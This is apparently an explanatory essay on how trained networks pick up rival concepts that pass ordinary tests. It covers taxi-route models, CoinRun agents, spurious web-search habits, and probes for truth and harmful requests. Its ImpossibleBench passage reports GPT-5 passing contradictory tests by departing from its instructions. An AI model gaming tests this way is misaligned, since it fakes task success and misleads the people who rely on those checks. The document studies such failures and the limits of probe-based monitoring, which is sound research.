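The first column may be a little unfair. A network trained only on shortest routes should give a low probability to a legal turn in the wrong direction, and the tests can count this as an error. This problem doesn't apply to the network trained on random routes, yet it still scored only half the possible marks on the test of whether it treats routes to the same state alike.

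Vafa and colleagues also drew the map that this second network's directions implied. It had streets running in physically impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. To test whether the network had learned the real map and only made occasional random errors, they added random errors to correct directions at the network's own error rate. The resulting map was much closer to Manhattan, so random errors didn't explain the strange streets.

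The faults mattered as soon as the car had to leave its planned route. The researchers replaced some of the network's turns with random legal ones, as if a road were closed, and let it continue. Without detours, 99 percent of the first network's routes were valid. With a 1 percent chance of a detour at each turn, only 69 percent were, and with a 10 percent chance, 8 percent. Its training routes averaged about 40 turns. If the test routes were about as long, a 1 percent chance per turn would put a detour in about a third of them. That is close to the 31 percent that failed, so a single detour was apparently often enough to make a route invalid.

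The network trained on random routes was much more robust, and 97 percent of its routes remained valid even when half of the turns were detours. Its training routes had gone through many places where a car would have no reason to be. An evaluator who checked only next turns would have had no reason to prefer this network.

### Rival goals in language-model agents

Both experiments used cases where the right concept and a wrong one lead to different behaviour, which are far more informative than ordinary cases. The standard agent could pass any number of ordinary levels, but at its 59.1 percent success rate on levels with a moved coin, it would have less than a 5 percent chance of getting the coin six times in a row. A real test would need more than six levels, because even an agent that has learned to seek the coin sometimes dies before reaching it.

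Someone had to think of "go right" before such a test could be set up in CoinRun. Vafa and colleagues didn't need to guess what their networks had learned instead of the map, but they needed the complete, correct map to compare routes against. Nobody has anything like that for a concept such as "harmful request", so people who test language models usually have to think of what else a model might have learned.

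*Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a language model that could search the web or run Python code. Half of its 1,000 training questions were factual and usually called for a search. The other half were mathematics problems, which called for code. In one version, every factual question also carried a label that looked like a web index entry but had no bearing on whether a search was needed.

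They then gave the agent school mathematics problems, each with and without the label. It searched the web on 40.1 percent of the problems with the label and 0.9 percent of those without. An agent whose training questions had no labels searched on 1.5 percent of the labelled problems. The first agent was about as accurate with the label (83.0 percent) as without it (84.4 percent), because it could ignore the search results and still work out the answer. An evaluator who marked only the answers would have missed the habit. The habit can do more harm, however. With a different cue, accuracy on the same problems was about 12 points lower.

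The agent formed these habits only for web search, which it had learned to use well. It made little progress on the mathematics in training, and labels that suggested code had little effect. If this pattern holds more generally, it is worrying, because a more capable agent would have more opportunities to learn a rival. Yang and colleagues removed the habit by having a second language model judge each search or use of Python during training, and penalising those it rated unnecessary. The judge had to identify which questions needed the tool, but it didn't need information about the label.

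*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a similar distraction that nobody planted. A language-model agent had to reach a goal on a grid, sometimes by first collecting a key to open a door, and it succeeded every time. Other grids had two equally short paths, with a useless key on one of them. The key still influenced the agent, perhaps because keys usually mean progress in games. CoinRun's researchers had seen something comparable in 2022, when an agent rewarded for opening chests went out of its way to collect more keys than it could use.

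Programming offers a more practical example. A model that writes what the user asked for and a model that only tries to pass the automatic tests get the same score when the tests are correct. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) separates the two by changing the tests to contradict the instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a program that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires it to say that 7 isn't prime. Any model that passes the changed tests must have departed from the instructions.

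OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 percent of these impossible tasks in a set based on real software projects, but only 2.9 percent in a set of short programming problems. On another version of the short problems, its rate fell from 92 percent to 1 percent when the instructions told it to stop and report any faulty test. One of the looser sets of instructions asked it both to follow the specification and to pass all the tests, which was impossible, so a pass there was not clearly wrong. Still, which goal GPT-5 followed depended on the task and the wording, so an evaluator who found it aiming to pass tests in one setting could not assume it would do the same in another.

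Further training might not remove a wrong goal. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) describes a small language model built to act randomly as one of two characters. "Alice" correctly answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and "Bob" did the reverse. The researchers rewarded the model for right answers to questions labelled A, and its accuracy on those rose from 40 to 63 percent. On the same questions labelled B, its accuracy fell from 40 percent to zero, because the training had selected Alice.

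They also analysed a simplified model mathematically. Suppose a system follows each policy i with a probability w<sub>i</sub>, which is larger the higher the policy's score η<sub>i</sub>. If r<sub>i</sub> is the policy's average reward on the training tasks and R̄ is the average over all the policies, training changes the score at the rate

$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt}=w_i\,(r_i-\bar R)$$

Policies that earn less than the best eventually disappear. But if two policies earn the same top reward r<sub>i</sub> in training, the one with the larger w<sub>i</sub> gains faster. The equation has no term for what either policy would do outside training. If the rival starts ahead, more training on the same tasks increases its lead.

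Barzdukas and colleagues also built a model that behaved much like Wittgenstein's pupil. Training it on tasks labelled 2025 improved its answers to those tasks, but it still did badly on tasks from 2026 and 2027. Further training on the 2026 tasks fixed its answers for that year but not for 2027. The results show that a model can keep passing after each round of correction and still fail on the next kind of case. Because the researchers deliberately put these policies into their models, the results aren't evidence that ordinary training creates them.

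### Looking for rivals inside the network

When nobody can list the rivals, an evaluator might look for them by examining the network itself. Langosco and colleagues tried this with CoinRun. Their agent had one part that chose actions and another, called the critic, that estimated how much reward was coming. The critic's estimate was much higher near the end of a level, and the presence of a visible coin made no noticeable difference. When the researchers checked which pixels affected the estimate, the end wall mattered at least as much as the coin.

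This suggested that the agent had learned to go to the wall. To test this, the researchers made a wall that it could walk through. The agent reached this wall 114 times, and each time it walked through and kept going right. The critic was a good clue that the coin didn't matter, but the part that chose the actions had learned something else, and the researchers needed another test of behaviour to discover that.

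Researchers often study language models with a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect a concept from a network's internal activity. For example, they might record the activity as a model processes true and false answers, then train the probe to tell the two apart. A probe learns from a finite number of examples too, so it can pick up a rival concept.

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), Lampinen, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a probe for factual answers on the Gemma 3 model, using simple yes-or-no questions. The probe cleanly separated right from wrong answers to questions it hadn't seen. They then told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should give the opposite of each real answer. After a few exchanges, the probe rated the false answers as more factual than the true ones.

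The researchers suspect the probe had learned to detect the answer the model was supposed to give. In ordinary conversation that is also the true answer, just as the coin was also at the right-hand end. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) credits work from 2024 with a similar observation. If researchers train a probe only on cases where a model answers truthfully, the examples don't separate "correct" from "what the model will say".

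Lampinen and colleagues then included opposite-day examples in the probe's training, much as the CoinRun researchers had included random coin placements in 2 percent of training levels. The new probe remained fairly stable on general science questions, even late in a long conversation. But its ratings flipped again during a role-play in which the model described the spiritual power of chakras and ended up calling itself a god. The flip occurred on questions about the subject of that conversation. The model may have been representing what was true for the character it was playing. The effect was much weaker when the text was clearly a science-fiction story.

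Other results are more encouraging. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes for truth work better in more capable models. In a small Llama model, probes trained on ordinary statements failed on negated ones for all six topics tested, but in a much larger model they succeeded on all six. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that a probe trained on one kind of lying scored about 0.28 on other kinds of true and false statements. Guessing scores 0.5, so the probe usually ranked them the wrong way round. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on each. Probes could therefore read truth from the network, but only after someone had supplied labelled examples of each kind.

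Even an accurate probe shows only that the information is in the network, which may not be using it. Vafa and colleagues trained a probe to read the car's current intersection from their taxi networks, and it was right more than 90 percent of the time, including for the network that got lost after a detour. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) notes that several different descriptions of the world may be readable from the same network, and that a standard probe can't show which one the network relies on.

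They suggest teaching the network something new and seeing how it generalises. They trained one to predict the orbits of planets, which it did accurately, and then gave it a few examples of gravitational force. A system that had learned Newton's laws should have picked this up easily. Instead, the network's predictions implied a nonsensical law of gravity, which changed with the set of data. With this method, the tester doesn't have to guess what the network might have learned instead, but must still know the right answer in full, as in the taxi test.

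Harmful requests are a harder case, because people can recognise many of them without being able to write down the rule. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested probes for such requests. On prompts designed to defeat keyword matching, the probes clearly did better than a method that used only the words. But on a separate set of prompts, much of that advantage disappeared, and the probes flagged 29 to 42 percent of harmless requests that sounded harmful. The probes had partly learned "sounds alarming", which a tester might worry the model had learned too. Before using such a probe to check the model, she would have to test the probe itself on the same harmless but alarming requests.
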